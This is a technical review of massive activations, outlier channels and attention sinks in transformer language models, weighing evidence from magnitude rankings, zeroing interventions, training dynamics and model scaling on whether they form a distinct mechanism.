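# Massive activations, outlier dimensions and attention sinks: a separate mechanism in transformers or the extreme of a continuous distribution?

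## Background: how a transformer carries information and what stands out in it

Nearly all current language models are built on the transformer, a type of neural network. Most of the numbers inside a trained transformer are modest in size, but researchers have named three kinds of exception. Massive activations are single values hundreds to tens of thousands of times the typical one. Outlier dimensions are coordinates that are large across many tokens. Attention sinks are tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention while carrying little content. The three often occur together, frequently on the same token. Researchers still disagree about whether they are a separate phenomenon, with a distinct cause and function, or only the top of a continuous range of magnitudes.

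The dispute matters to engineers who store a model's activations in eight bits or fewer to run it more cheaply. They often set the scale to cover the largest value they have seen. A few extreme values can then waste most of the available levels on numbers that rarely occur, as Chen, Tian and colleagues explain in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026).

### The residual stream and its blocks

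A tokeniser cuts the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding table turns each token into a vector of d numbers. In LLaMA2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, d is 4,096. The network carries one vector per token through every layer, and this running vector is called the residual stream. Each of its coordinates is a channel, or dimension. An activation is a single number in the stream, identified by its layer, token and channel.

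The vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA2-7B. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token by itself. Blocks do not replace the vector. They add to it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update for a token's vector h as

h_next = h + F(RMSNorm(h)),

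where F is the computation of the block. This is the pre-norm design: the block takes in a normalised copy of the stream, and its output goes onto the unnormalised original. The stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the sum of all block outputs so far. If an early block adds 2,000 to one channel, the 2,000 stays there through the following layers until some later block adds something close to −2,000. Sun, Canziani and colleagues use the term step-up block for an early block whose output first contains massive activations.

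In the Llama family the feed-forward block multiplies the normalised vector by two weight matrices, W_gate and W_up, which carry it into a space three or four times wider. It passes the first result through a smooth nonlinear function called SiLU, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and brings the product back to d channels with a third matrix:

F(x) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)).

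Because two functions of the same input multiply each other, the output can grow roughly with the square of a component of the input.

Attention runs in parallel heads. Each head turns every token's normalised vector into three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. For the token at position t, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of each visible token j, divides by the square root of the head's dimension to get a score z_tj, and applies the softmax function:

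a_tj = exp(z_tj) / Σ_k exp(z_tk).

The output for the token is the average of the values, weighted by a. Each weight is a positive exponential divided by the total of all the exponentials, so the weights always sum to one. Even when no key in the context suits the query, the full unit of weight is still divided among the tokens in the context.

Language models learn to predict the next token, so a causal mask keeps each token from attending to later ones. It sets their scores to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly 1, while the second divides its weight between two tokens and the third among three. The first token is also the only one that every token in the text can attend to. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested the mask's effect by removing it for the first ten positions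 of a GPT-2 model that they trained. One token still dominated the attention, but it was the fifth rather than the first.

### What normalisation does to a large value

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced RMSNorm as a cheaper form of LayerNorm, an earlier method that also subtracts the vector's mean. For a vector x with d channels,

RMSNorm(x)_i = g_i · x_i / rms(x), with rms(x) = √((x_1² + … + x_d²) / d),

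where g_i is a learned gain for channel i.

Multiply the whole of x by ten, and rms(x) also grows tenfold. The two factors cancel, so the next block's input is exactly what it was before, and so is its output. (Scale is still not quite free in the forward direction, because that output now joins a vector ten times as long and turns it less.)

All this concerns the vector as a whole. If a single channel grows on its own, the vector's direction changes, which affects what the next block computes. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) states that a channel can become very large without much altering the next block's computation. This is true only once the channel already dominates the vector, as a small example shows.

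Suppose a vector has 4,096 channels, one holding 1,000 and the rest holding values of magnitude 1, and all gains are 1. The mean square is about 245, so the rms is about 15.7. Normalisation divides every entry by the rms, which reduces the large entry to 63.9 and the small ones to a magnitude of 0.064. If the large entry had also been 1, the others would have kept their magnitude of 1, so one channel has shrunk all the others nearly sixteenfold. Doubling the large entry to 2,000 barely changes its normalised value, now 64.0, but halves the small ones to 0.032. With gains set aside, no normalised entry can exceed √d, where d is the number of channels, so the limit here is 64.

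The small entries keep their proportions to one another, but with the large channel at 1,000 they make up only 0.4 per cent of the vector's squared length. Two tokens with the same dominant channel and the same sign in it therefore give the next block nearly identical inputs, however much they differ in their other channels.

Training runs in the other direction. Backpropagation starts from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and works from the last layer to the first, computing how the loss would change with each number in the network. These rates of change are the gradient. At an RMSNorm the gradient passes through the derivative of the formula above, and that derivative contains the factor 1/rms(x). Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, state the result as a bound. If y is the output of the normalisation and L the loss, then

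‖∇_x L‖ ≤ max|g_i| · ‖∇_y L‖ / rms(x).

Multiplying x by ten while holding the gradient at y fixed reduces the gradient at x to a tenth of its size. In the worked case, one channel lowers the bound by a factor of nearly sixteen.

The bound covers only the gradient's path through the block. The residual addition gives the gradient a second path around the block, which leaves it unchanged. A token with a huge vector therefore still receives a training signal from later layers, but each block's own computation contributes less to that signal. McClendon and colleagues add that LayerNorm's derivative has the same 1/rms factor, apart from the centring, so the argument also applies to models that use LayerNorm, such as GPT-2.

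### The three phenomena defined

A massive activation is an activation far larger than the others in its layer, found at very few tokens and in a few fixed channels. Sun, Chen and colleagues named massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). In LLaMA2-7B, they found them in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. A token that carries massive activations is called a spike token.

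An outlier dimension, or outlier feature, is a channel whose values are unusually large across many tokens and layers. In GPT2-Medium, a model of 350 million parameters, Kaul and colleagues show that a few channels stand out at every position in the text, with the most extreme values at the first position. Sun, Chen and colleagues use a criterion that Tim Dettmers and others proposed in 2022. To meet it, a channel must have magnitudes above 6 at more than 25 per cent of layers and 6 per cent of tokens, on more than 90 of 100 test sequences. A channel with one enormous value at a single token of a long text therefore does not qualify.

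An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many heads regardless of its meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. The usual sink is the first token, which receives 52 per cent of all attention in GPT2-Medium, according to Kaul and colleagues. In the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the term only to tokens that contribute little information despite receiving heavy attention.

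### Measures of size and of attention

Sun, Chen and colleagues proposed a threshold, which they describe as loose, for calling an activation massive. Its magnitude must be above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state (all tokens and channels at one layer). This threshold picks out candidates but cannot show that they differ in kind from values just below it. McClendon and colleagues note that smaller models have the same pattern, with values that never reach 100.

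Chen, Tian and colleagues applied the threshold to 24 recent open checkpoints, taking the median over the token's own channels, and 20 passed. Of the four that failed, Qwen2.5-1.5B has a peak near 8,000, but the typical channel at that token is also large, so the ratio is only about 574. The other three, all Qwen3.5 models, have small values throughout, with peaks between 122 and 956. The count of 20 is slightly uncertain, because the printed values for two of the passing models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B, give ratios of only about 59 and 740, so these models could only pass at some other token or layer. A yes-or-no test gives the same result for a peak of 8,000 as for a peak of 122, and Chen, Tian and colleagues prefer to report the largest magnitude itself.

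The max-to-median ratio measures how far the largest activation stands out, without setting a cut-off. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) computes it over a layer's hidden state for a given input, dividing the largest magnitude by the median. McClendon and colleagues later narrowed it to the channels of a single token, the attention sink. The ratio can rise even while the largest activation shrinks. In a 51-million-parameter model that McClendon and colleagues trained, the dominant channel at layer 5 peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank, but the median fell faster, so the ratio kept climbing, to about 400.

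Kurtosis summarises the spread of a token's channel values in one number, the mean fourth power of their deviations from the mean divided by the square of their mean squared deviation. Normally distributed values give about 3. When one channel dominates, kurtosis grows in proportion to the number of channels, d, and the version in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) has a maximum of d. High kurtosis is good evidence that a few channels dominate, and it indicates roughly how few. But near its maximum it barely changes with the size of those channels, and its values can't be compared across models of different width. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related measure, the entropy of the channels' shares of the squared length, but any such measure of concentration also fails to capture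 absolute size.

None of these measures can distinguish a single channel far larger than the rest from the largest in a gradual progression. McClendon and colleagues use isolation to do this. They sort the magnitudes at the sink token and take the largest ratio between neighbours. Four invented vectors of 4,096 channels show where the measures give different results. All channels not listed have magnitude 1.

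| Large channels | Small entries after RMSNorm | Max-to-median ratio | Kurtosis | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 1,000 | 0.064 | 1,000 | about 4,060 | 1,000 |
| One at 2,000 | 0.032 | 2,000 | about 4,090 | 2,000 |
| Two at 1,000 | 0.045 | 1,000 | about 2,040 | 1,000 |
| Ten, halving from 1,000 to about 2 | 0.055 | 1,000 | about 2,440 | 2 |

Isolation bears most directly on the dispute. It is meaningful only among the leading channels, because the ratio between two values close to zero can be enormous without being significant. Even among the leading channels, a moderate gap does not rule out a continuum. Suppose that the share of values above size s falls off as 1/s, a smooth distribution with a heavy tail. Then the largest value in a sample will be more than ten times the second largest in about one sample out of ten. A gap is persuasive evidence against a continuum when it is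 wide, or when it recurs across models, layers and inputs.

The sink ratio measures attention rather than size. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, take texts of 64 tokens and average, for each head, the attention weight that all positions give to the first token. The sink ratio is the percentage of a model's heads whose average exceeds 0.3, which is 99% for LLaMA3-8B and 77% for GPT2-XL. If every token spread its attention evenly over the tokens it could see, the average would be about 0.07, so the threshold is roughly four times that. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled basis for the threshold. The choice may not matter much for comparisons, since *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports the same overall trends at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5.

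Text length matters more. The sink ratio tends to fall as texts grow, so figures from texts of different lengths are not comparable. The survey by Su and colleagues includes another criterion that is even more sensitive to length. It counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds some multiple of the average over tokens, and one earlier work set the multiple at 1,000. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so the average received is always 1 and the most a token can receive is the number of tokens in the text. With that threshold, no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can count as a sink. Both criteria also ignore what the token contains, so a high sink ratio does not establish that the favoured token is uninformative.

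### Three senses of "special"

The claim that massive activations are qualitatively special could be about their size, origin or function. There could be a gap in size between them and the next largest values. A mechanism in the architecture or the training could produce them but not ordinary large values. Or they could do a job in the network that other activations, even fairly large ones, do not do.

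These do not always occur together. A single growth process acting on every channel can open a gap if the largest channels keep their size while the rest shrink. In Pythia-410m, an open model with published training checkpoints, McClendon and colleagues found that the max-to-median ratio had largely settled by about step 10,000, while isolation kept rising to about 17 at step 143,000. Conversely, a separate cause need not leave a gap, just as a hormonal disorder accounts for some of the tallest people in a population without any break in the range of heights. Any channel large enough to dominate a token's rms will weaken the gradient that returns through the normalisation, regardless of what made it large or how many other channels are nearly as large.

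Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Sorted magnitudes are evidence about the gap. Testing a claim about origin requires training runs that change the suspected cause. For function, the obvious experiment is to disable a massive activation, disable another channel of similar size, and compare the damage. McClendon and colleagues could run such controls only in their small, briefly trained models, because a model with a wide gap has no other channel of similar size.

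## The case that massive activations are a separate kind

Sun, Chen and colleagues presented massive activations in 2024 as a new type of outlier, and theirs is still the fullest case for treating them as a separate kind. They found that the same few values appear in the same channels, at the same depth and at nearly the same size on every text, and that setting those values to zero made two models stop working. The size of the activations is weaker evidence. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B is about 10,000 times the median, and LLaMA2-70B has values above 15,000, but a distribution with a heavy enough tail could also produce such numbers.

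### Where the values sit

Sun, Chen and colleagues located the massive activations by running each model on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens from RedPajama, an open training dataset. A single layer of LLaMA2-7B produces almost 17 million activations for one such sequence, and at most four of them are massive. Across models, the count is often below ten.

Within each model, massive activations appear in the same channels whatever the text. These are channels 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B, 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B, and 2070 and 3398 in Mixtral-8x7B. Mistral-7B also has them in channel 2070, which led Sun, Chen and colleagues to suspect that Mixtral began as a copy of Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning for chat left the positions and values of massive activations largely unchanged, except that in Mixtral they no longer appeared at the line break.

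The tokens vary more and follow three patterns. In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token carries massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break carries them as well, so a text with neither has two massive activations instead of four. LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 also have them at other delimiters and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and", "of" and "from".

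Sun, Chen and colleagues conjecture that massive activations appear on the first token because every training text has one and every later token can attend to it, and on full stops because a full stop has little meaning to lose if a large constant overwrites it. They proposed this after observing the pattern, but part of it has held up. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in nearly all the models they tested, whatever token comes first acquires massive activations, regardless of its meaning.

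There are exceptions. *House of Cards* (2024) reports texts on which the first token of Mistral-7B has no massive activations. Adding the BOS token (a special marker for the beginning of a sequence) at the front gives that token massive activations and removes them from the first delimiter. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found massive activations at "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B. These are ordinary content words, which the conjecture that massive activations occur at tokens with little meaning does not predict. Owen and colleagues did confirm, across a much wider set of models, that massive activations are few and occupy very few channels.

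Massive activations appear in the same channels across texts, which rules out the view that they are chance extremes drawn independently from a single long-tailed distribution. If they were, the largest would land in a different channel on each text. But the activations could still form a continuous distribution in which each channel has its own typical size. The same channel would then always rank first, even if the next was nearly as large.

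### A sudden start and a long plateau

In LLaMA2-7B the massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2 and keep nearly the same values until layer 30 of 32. They start at layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B and at layer 9 in LLaMA2-70B. Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded from the sudden start that the values do not accumulate gradually and must come from "a rather different mechanism". In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found a similar sudden jump in models of several sizes and families. At one layer, the values rise several hundredfold over the layer before. In Qwen3-4B this jump happens at layer 7.

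The end of the plateau is almost as orderly. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, separated the large values that blocks newly produce from those that the residual stream carries forward. In channel 4743 of LLaMA2-13B, early layers contribute about −1,211 on average, and the last two layers contribute about +415 and +824, which leaves a sum of about 28. Values that were large only by accident would not be expected to cancel this closely.

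Not all models show this profile. In Phi-2 and the OPT models the values build up over many layers. This weakens any argument that massive activations must have a separate mechanism because they appear suddenly, since either these models have a different phenomenon or sudden appearance is not essential to it. Owen and colleagues found magnitudes that keep rising with depth in Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma-3 models, all of which normalise the output of each block as well as its input. In Falcon-2-11B the magnitudes climb in several steps.

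Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches. In two of them, CLIP and DINOv2, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only in later layers. These activations still occur in fixed channels, but at patches that change from image to image. MAE ViT-L, also a vision transformer, has no massive activations, although its channel 927 has large values at every patch.

The plateau depends on how often a model uses full attention. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied models in which most layers use linear attention, which needs less computation because it keeps a fixed-size summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. The largest activation at the sink token peaks immediately before each full-attention layer and falls afterwards. With one full-attention layer in twelve, the value between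 peaks averages 7 to 27 per cent of the lower neighbouring peak across five designs with 1.3 billion parameters. With one in three, it averages 78 to 93 per cent, and the peaks nearly merge into the plateau.

Su, Sun and colleagues also trained small models with a single full-attention layer placed early, midway or late, and the peak in the large values moved with that layer. This shift is better evidence for a specific origin than the plateau was, because the experiment changed the suspected cause.

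### How constant they are

Sun, Chen and colleagues measured how much the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B vary over the 100 sequences, and compared these activations with three other positions in the hidden state, chosen by average magnitude. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Position, by magnitude | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2556.8 ± 141.0 | −1277.5 ± 14.6 |
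| Second largest | −1507.0 ± 83.0 | −787.8 ± 8.0 |
| Top 1% | −0.14 ± 0.6 | 0.9 ± 0.7 |
| Top 10% | 0.0 ± 0.5 | −0.3 ± 0.8 |
| Median | 0.2 ± 0.3 | −0.3 ± 0.6 |

The standard deviation of the largest value is 5.5 per cent of its mean in the smaller model and 1.1 per cent in the larger. At the other positions, the standard deviation is at least three quarters of the mean, and in most cases it is well above the mean.

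"Constant" here means that the activation varies little relative to its size. In absolute terms, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B varies over 200 times as much as the one at the top 1% position. Relative variation matters more, because RMSNorm cancels nearly all of any percentage change that the two massive channels share.

The comparison is weakened by mixing tokens. A position picked by rank from 4,096 tokens will usually fall on a later token, where each text has a different word in a different context. The massive activations fall mostly on the first token, which can attend only to itself. Part of the contrast may therefore come from the difference between first and later tokens. A cleaner test would compare the massive channels with smaller channels at the same token.

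Shi and colleagues later gave Qwen3-4B inputs from several tasks and found that the first token's whole vector keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers. Qwen3-4B has no BOS token, so the inputs began with different tokens and the uniformity cannot come from a shared embedding. However, direction is an insensitive measure here, because two or three huge channels almost determine it. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) fits the normalised vectors of sink tokens to a few fixed templates. LLaMA2-7B needs two, which are nearly identical. Mistral-7B needs three, which share a dominant negative entry but differ visibly in their secondary entries. If those secondary entries also repeat across inputs, constancy is a property of the spike token's whole vector and does not distinguish its largest entries from the merely large ones.

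### Removing the values and fixing them

The argument depends mainly on the interventions. Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations once, in the hidden state where they first appear (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B, layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B), and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They set the values to zero in one condition and to their averages over the 100 RedPajama sequences in the other.

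They measured perplexity on three collections of text and accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests, with no examples in the prompt. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5.47 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 5.5 equally likely tokens.

| Model and intervention | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Mean accuracy |
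|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, original | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, original | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | 5729 | 5526 | 4759 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Deleting four activations out of millions lowered LLaMA2-7B's score on the five tests to about the level of random guessing, but replacing them with constants changed almost nothing. Random guessing would score about 40 per cent, because three of the tests offer two answers and two offer four. Sun, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they altered the two largest activations at layer 13 of the CLIP image model.

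"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" concludes that massive activations are "fixed but important biases". In a neural network, a bias is a constant that the network adds regardless of its input. If this is right, massive activations have a different function from ordinary activations, which carry information about the text.

### What follows from the interventions

The control is too weak to show that massive activations are a separate kind. Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed an equal number of activations of about median size and found no loss of performance. In LLaMA2-7B, this compares deleting a value of about 2,557 with deleting one of about 0.2. Any theory in which large values matter more than small ones predicts this result, including the theory that massive activations are the top of a continuous range.

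Later experiments have the same gap. They compare zeroing the largest activations with zeroing random ones, which is better than having no control, but a random activation is nearly always small. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, zeroed the four largest activations in a small GPT model, and accuracy fell from 63.5 to 26.0 per cent. Zeroing four random ones left it at 63.7. In Pythia-160M, zeroing the top six reduced accuracy from 41.2 to 21.1 per cent, against 40.6 for six random ones. Su, Sun and colleagues zeroed four of the first token's coordinates before every full-attention layer of a 340-million-parameter hybrid model. Average accuracy on four retrieval tasks fell from 28.9 to 4.5 per cent when they zeroed the largest coordinates, and was 29.3 when they zeroed random ones.

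Zeroing massive activations deletes a large constant, but it also changes the divisor in the next RMSNorm. A token with values of 2,557 and −1,507 in two of its 4,096 channels has an rms of at least 46. If its other entries were of magnitude 1, zeroing those two would reduce the rms to about 1 and make every other entry about 46 times larger in the next block's input. The collapse might then come from amplifying values that were previously negligible. Su, Sun and colleagues tested this in their hybrids by holding the divisor at its original value. Substantial losses remained, so the divisor is not the whole explanation there, though LLaMA2-7B could be different.

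A puzzling result from Raman and colleagues keeps the question open. They zeroed the oversized values inside the feed-forward block, just before its last matrix, and report that this also removes the massive activations from the residual stream. Perplexity in LLaMA2-13B rose only from 4.36 to 4.37. When they instead zeroed the massive activations at the output of the same block, perplexity rose above a million. Perhaps the model works without massive activations as long as they never form, and breaks only when someone zeroes the largest entries of a vector the block has already written. One result is weak support for such a broad claim, but it does conflict with the idea that the model needs the constant itself.

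The set-to-mean result shows that massive activations hold constants, but not that only massive activations do, or that constants form a category of their own. The values vary so little that replacing them with their averages is a small change, and normalisation makes it smaller still. A channel that held the value 5 on every text would pass the same test. Ordinary activations apparently would too. The median-sized position in LLaMA2-7B averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so setting it to its mean is nearly the same as setting it to zero, and the control showed that setting a handful of such activations to zero is harmless.

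Two other experiments also replaced massive activations with a "mean", but not the same mean as in the 2024 experiment, so their bad outcomes do not contradict its result. Raman and colleagues used the average of the whole tensor, and Su, Sun and colleagues used the channel's average over the tokens of the prompt. Both averages mix the massive value with many ordinary ones, so substituting them removes most of it. The tensor average did about as much harm as zeroing. The prompt average did less harm than zeroing in a hybrid model with 340 million parameters, where mean retrieval accuracy fell from 28.9 per cent to 21.9 with the prompt average and to 4.5 with zeroing. It did more harm in a hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters, where accuracy fell from 47.1 per cent to 21.9 with the prompt average and to 28.9 with zeroing. These experiments show that not every replacement value preserves the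 model's performance.

Another finding by Su, Sun and colleagues bears on whether the supposed kind would consist of single activations or groups of them. In a 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid with one full-attention layer in twelve, zeroing only the largest coordinate before each full-attention layer left average accuracy on ten tasks almost unchanged, at 62.6 per cent against 62.5 normally. Zeroing the two largest lowered it to 61.1 per cent, and zeroing the four largest lowered it to 25.9. In a 340-million-parameter hybrid with more frequent full attention, however, zeroing the largest alone cut accuracy from 46.6 to 25.2 per cent.

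### Replication in other models

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran the language-model interventions on two closely related models. Owen and colleagues repeated them on 18 open models and found massive activations in all but one, OLMo-2-7B. They computed the replacement averages from 100 RedPajama samples, one for first tokens and one for later tokens, and applied them to different texts. The table gives perplexity on WikiText. As in the 2024 experiments, inputs have no BOS token. The exceptions are inputs to the three models marked with an asterisk, which have massive activations only when the BOS token is present.

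| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30.22 | 30.21 | 30.21 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.97 | 10.98 | 10.97 |
| Phi-2 | 62.13 | 62.26 | 61.94 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.67 | 11.72 | 11.65 |
| Phi-4 | 6.06 | 6.18 | 6.05 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.87 | 5.29 | 4.87 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.35 | 15.87 | 14.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B* | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.88 | 117.27 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B* | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
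| Gemma-3-4B | 8.47 | 266.79 | 9.00 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 9.07 | 7,365 | 9.09 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.10 | 9,014 | 7.10 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.12 | 8,115 | 5.12 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 7.28 | 22,145 | 7.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.00 | 1.8 million | 4.98 |
| Gemma-7B* | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |

The 2024 paper's claim that massive activations are fixed generalises well. Replacing them with constants works almost perfectly in 15 of the 17 models and tolerably in the other two, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B (right-hand column). Its claim that they are important does not generalise. In eight models, deleting them raises perplexity by about 11 per cent or less, and in GPT-2 it has no measurable effect (middle column). The damage can be greater on other texts. For Falcon-2-11B, the increase reaches 22 per cent on PG-19, a collection of books.

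A defender of the original claim could reply that deletion was harmless in some models because the intervention was weak. Owen and colleagues zeroed the values only where they first appear. In a model like Falcon-2-11B, whose largest activation climbs in several steps, later blocks may write the value again. This would also explain the one weak pattern that Owen and colleagues noticed, that deletion tends to do most harm in models where the largest activation appears suddenly, stays flat and then disappears suddenly.

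The reply does not cover every case. Raman and colleagues, who set out to zero every massive activation that the blocks newly produce, also found GPT-2 almost unaffected, with perplexity rising from 14.8 to 14.9. (They evidently used the 1,600-channel version, since one of the values was in channel 1591.) Gemma-7B is an exception in the opposite direction. Its largest activation spikes at the last layer, yet deletion does more damage in Gemma-7B than in any other model tested.

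Leaving out the BOS token removes the massive activations from three of the Gemma models and raises perplexity steeply, in Gemma-2-9B from 6.4 to 123. Zeroing that model's massive activations while keeping the token raises perplexity only to 7.1. Most of the harm from omitting the token must therefore have another cause, probably that the model was trained on few or no texts without it.

Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models will break when their massive activations are set to zero. The design of the feed-forward block does not predict it. Of the eight models that zeroing harms little, four lack the gating that the Llama family uses, and four (Phi-4 and three Gemma models) have it. The effect also varies within the Gemma-3 family. Zeroing barely affects Gemma-3-1B and raises the perplexity of Gemma-3-12B by about a tenth, but it raises that of Gemma-3-4B, which lies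 between them in size, more than thirtyfold. If massive activations had to be indispensable by definition, the large values in Gemma-3-4B would count and those in Gemma-3-1B would not, although both pass the same test of size.

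## The case that they are the top of a continuum

On the opposing view, massive activations are the largest members of a population of large channels, and a channel's size determines how it grows, how it shrinks and how it affects the network. This view is compatible with a gap between the largest values and the rest in a fully trained model, provided that the gap comes from a process that acts on all large channels. The best evidence for it comes from models in training, while the sorted magnitudes of fully trained models are mostly evidence against it.

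### Ranked magnitudes in three models

Sun, Chen and colleagues list the largest magnitudes in one hidden state from each of three models. The table's last row adds the largest ratio between consecutive magnitudes among the top five.

| Rank | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,622 | 1,264 | 7,100 |
| 2 | 1,547 | 781 | 5,296 |
| 3 | 802 | 51 | 1,014.5 |
| 4 | 477.3 | 50.5 | 467.8 |
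| 5 | 156.9 | 47.1 | 302.8 |
| 10 | 45.7 | 43.5 | 182.8 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 16.6 | 90.8 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Largest step in top five | 3.0 | 15.3 | 5.2 |

LLaMA2-13B has a clear gap, since its second value is 15.3 times its third, and the third to the tenth all lie between 43.5 and 51. In LLaMA2-7B the ratios between successive values in the top five are 1.7, 1.9, 1.7 and 3.0, with no obvious place to draw a line. The fifth value, 156.9, is above 100 but only about 785 times the median, and the threshold is at least about 1,000 times. The median of 0.2 is rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 630 to 1,050. Whether LLaMA2-7B has a fifth massive activation on this text therefore depends on the second decimal place of its median. Mixtral-8x7B lies between the other two models. Its second value is 5.2 times its third, and the ratios after that are smaller.

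LLaMA2-7B looks like a continuum, but its list of top magnitudes mixes tokens, which can hide a gap. The model has massive activations in the same two channels at each of two tokens. The first value is 1.69 times the second, and the third is 1.68 times the fourth, which suggests that the first pair belongs to one token and the second pair to the other. If so, the first token's magnitudes drop from 1,547 to 156.9 or less, a factor of at least 9.9, and the list descends evenly only because it merges the two tokens' values. Under any other pairing, the magnitudes at the token that holds 2,622 still drop by a factor of at least 5 at some point. Isolation avoids this problem because it uses the channels of a single token.

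The lower ranks give another reason to doubt that the top values continue the distribution below them. In LLaMA2-13B, activation magnitude grows by a factor of 2.6 from the hundredth rank to the tenth. A power-law tail would grow by about the same factor from the tenth rank to the first, reaching 114, but the actual maximum is 11 times that. The same extrapolation falls short by a factor of 13 in LLaMA2-7B and 19 in Mixtral-8x7B.

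An even heavier tail would not easily explain the gap in LLaMA2-13B, where the second-largest value is 15.3 times the third. If the share of values above size s falls off as 1/s, the chance that the value at rank k is at least r times the next is 1/r^k, so a gap this large would appear at that rank in only about one sample in 230. These calculations give only a rough idea of how unusual the top values are, because they treat activations as independent draws when they are not. Still, the sizes in these three models offer little support for the continuum view.

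### Growth with model size

Comparisons between models fit this view better. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* reports the max-to-median ratio for nine Pythia models. The ratio is computed over a whole hidden state and averaged over ten RedPajama sequences. The highest ratio is 83 in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion model and 3,200 in the 12-billion model. The ratio rises steeply up to a billion parameters, levels off, and rises again beyond 6 billion. Its standard error is about 2 per cent, so differences between texts cannot explain the trend.

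Massive activations do not begin at any particular model size. In Pythia-14M, a few activations at layer 3 clearly exceed all the others, occupy specific channels and persist across inputs, as in larger models. Yet none reaches 100, and the ratio of the largest to the median is 83, less than a tenth of what the 2024 threshold requires. A fixed threshold makes the phenomenon appear to start at whatever model size first crosses it, so the Pythia study dropped the threshold and tracked the largest activation in each layer.

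Some of this growth would occur even if the distribution kept the same shape, because larger models usually have more channels and the maximum of a heavy-tailed sample tends to rise with sample size. With the 1/s tail, doubling the number of channels typically doubles the maximum and leaves the median unchanged. But the max-to-median ratio would also rise smoothly if a separate mechanism set one group of channels apart in every model and grew stronger with model size. The trend shows that any cut-off is arbitrary, but it can't show whether a gap exists within a given model.

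Kaul and colleagues provide a second series from GPT-2 models they trained at four sizes. The table gives the largest activation at the first token and at all other tokens, averaged over layers.

| Parameters | Training steps | First token | Other tokens | First divided by other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 160,000 | 1,856 | 267 | 7.0 |
| 130 million | 320,000 | 7,018 | 1,015 | 6.9 |
| 350 million | 960,000 | 40,196 | 3,801 | 10.6 |
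| 1.4 billion | 600,000 | 56,798 | 7,051 | 8.1 |

The maximum at the first token grows about thirtyfold over the series, and the maximum elsewhere grows almost as much. Such parallel growth would be expected if the first token's values were the upper end of a single distribution. However, Kaul and colleagues argue that the large values across all tokens and the attention that the first token receives have different causes, and parallel growth is too weak as evidence to refute them.

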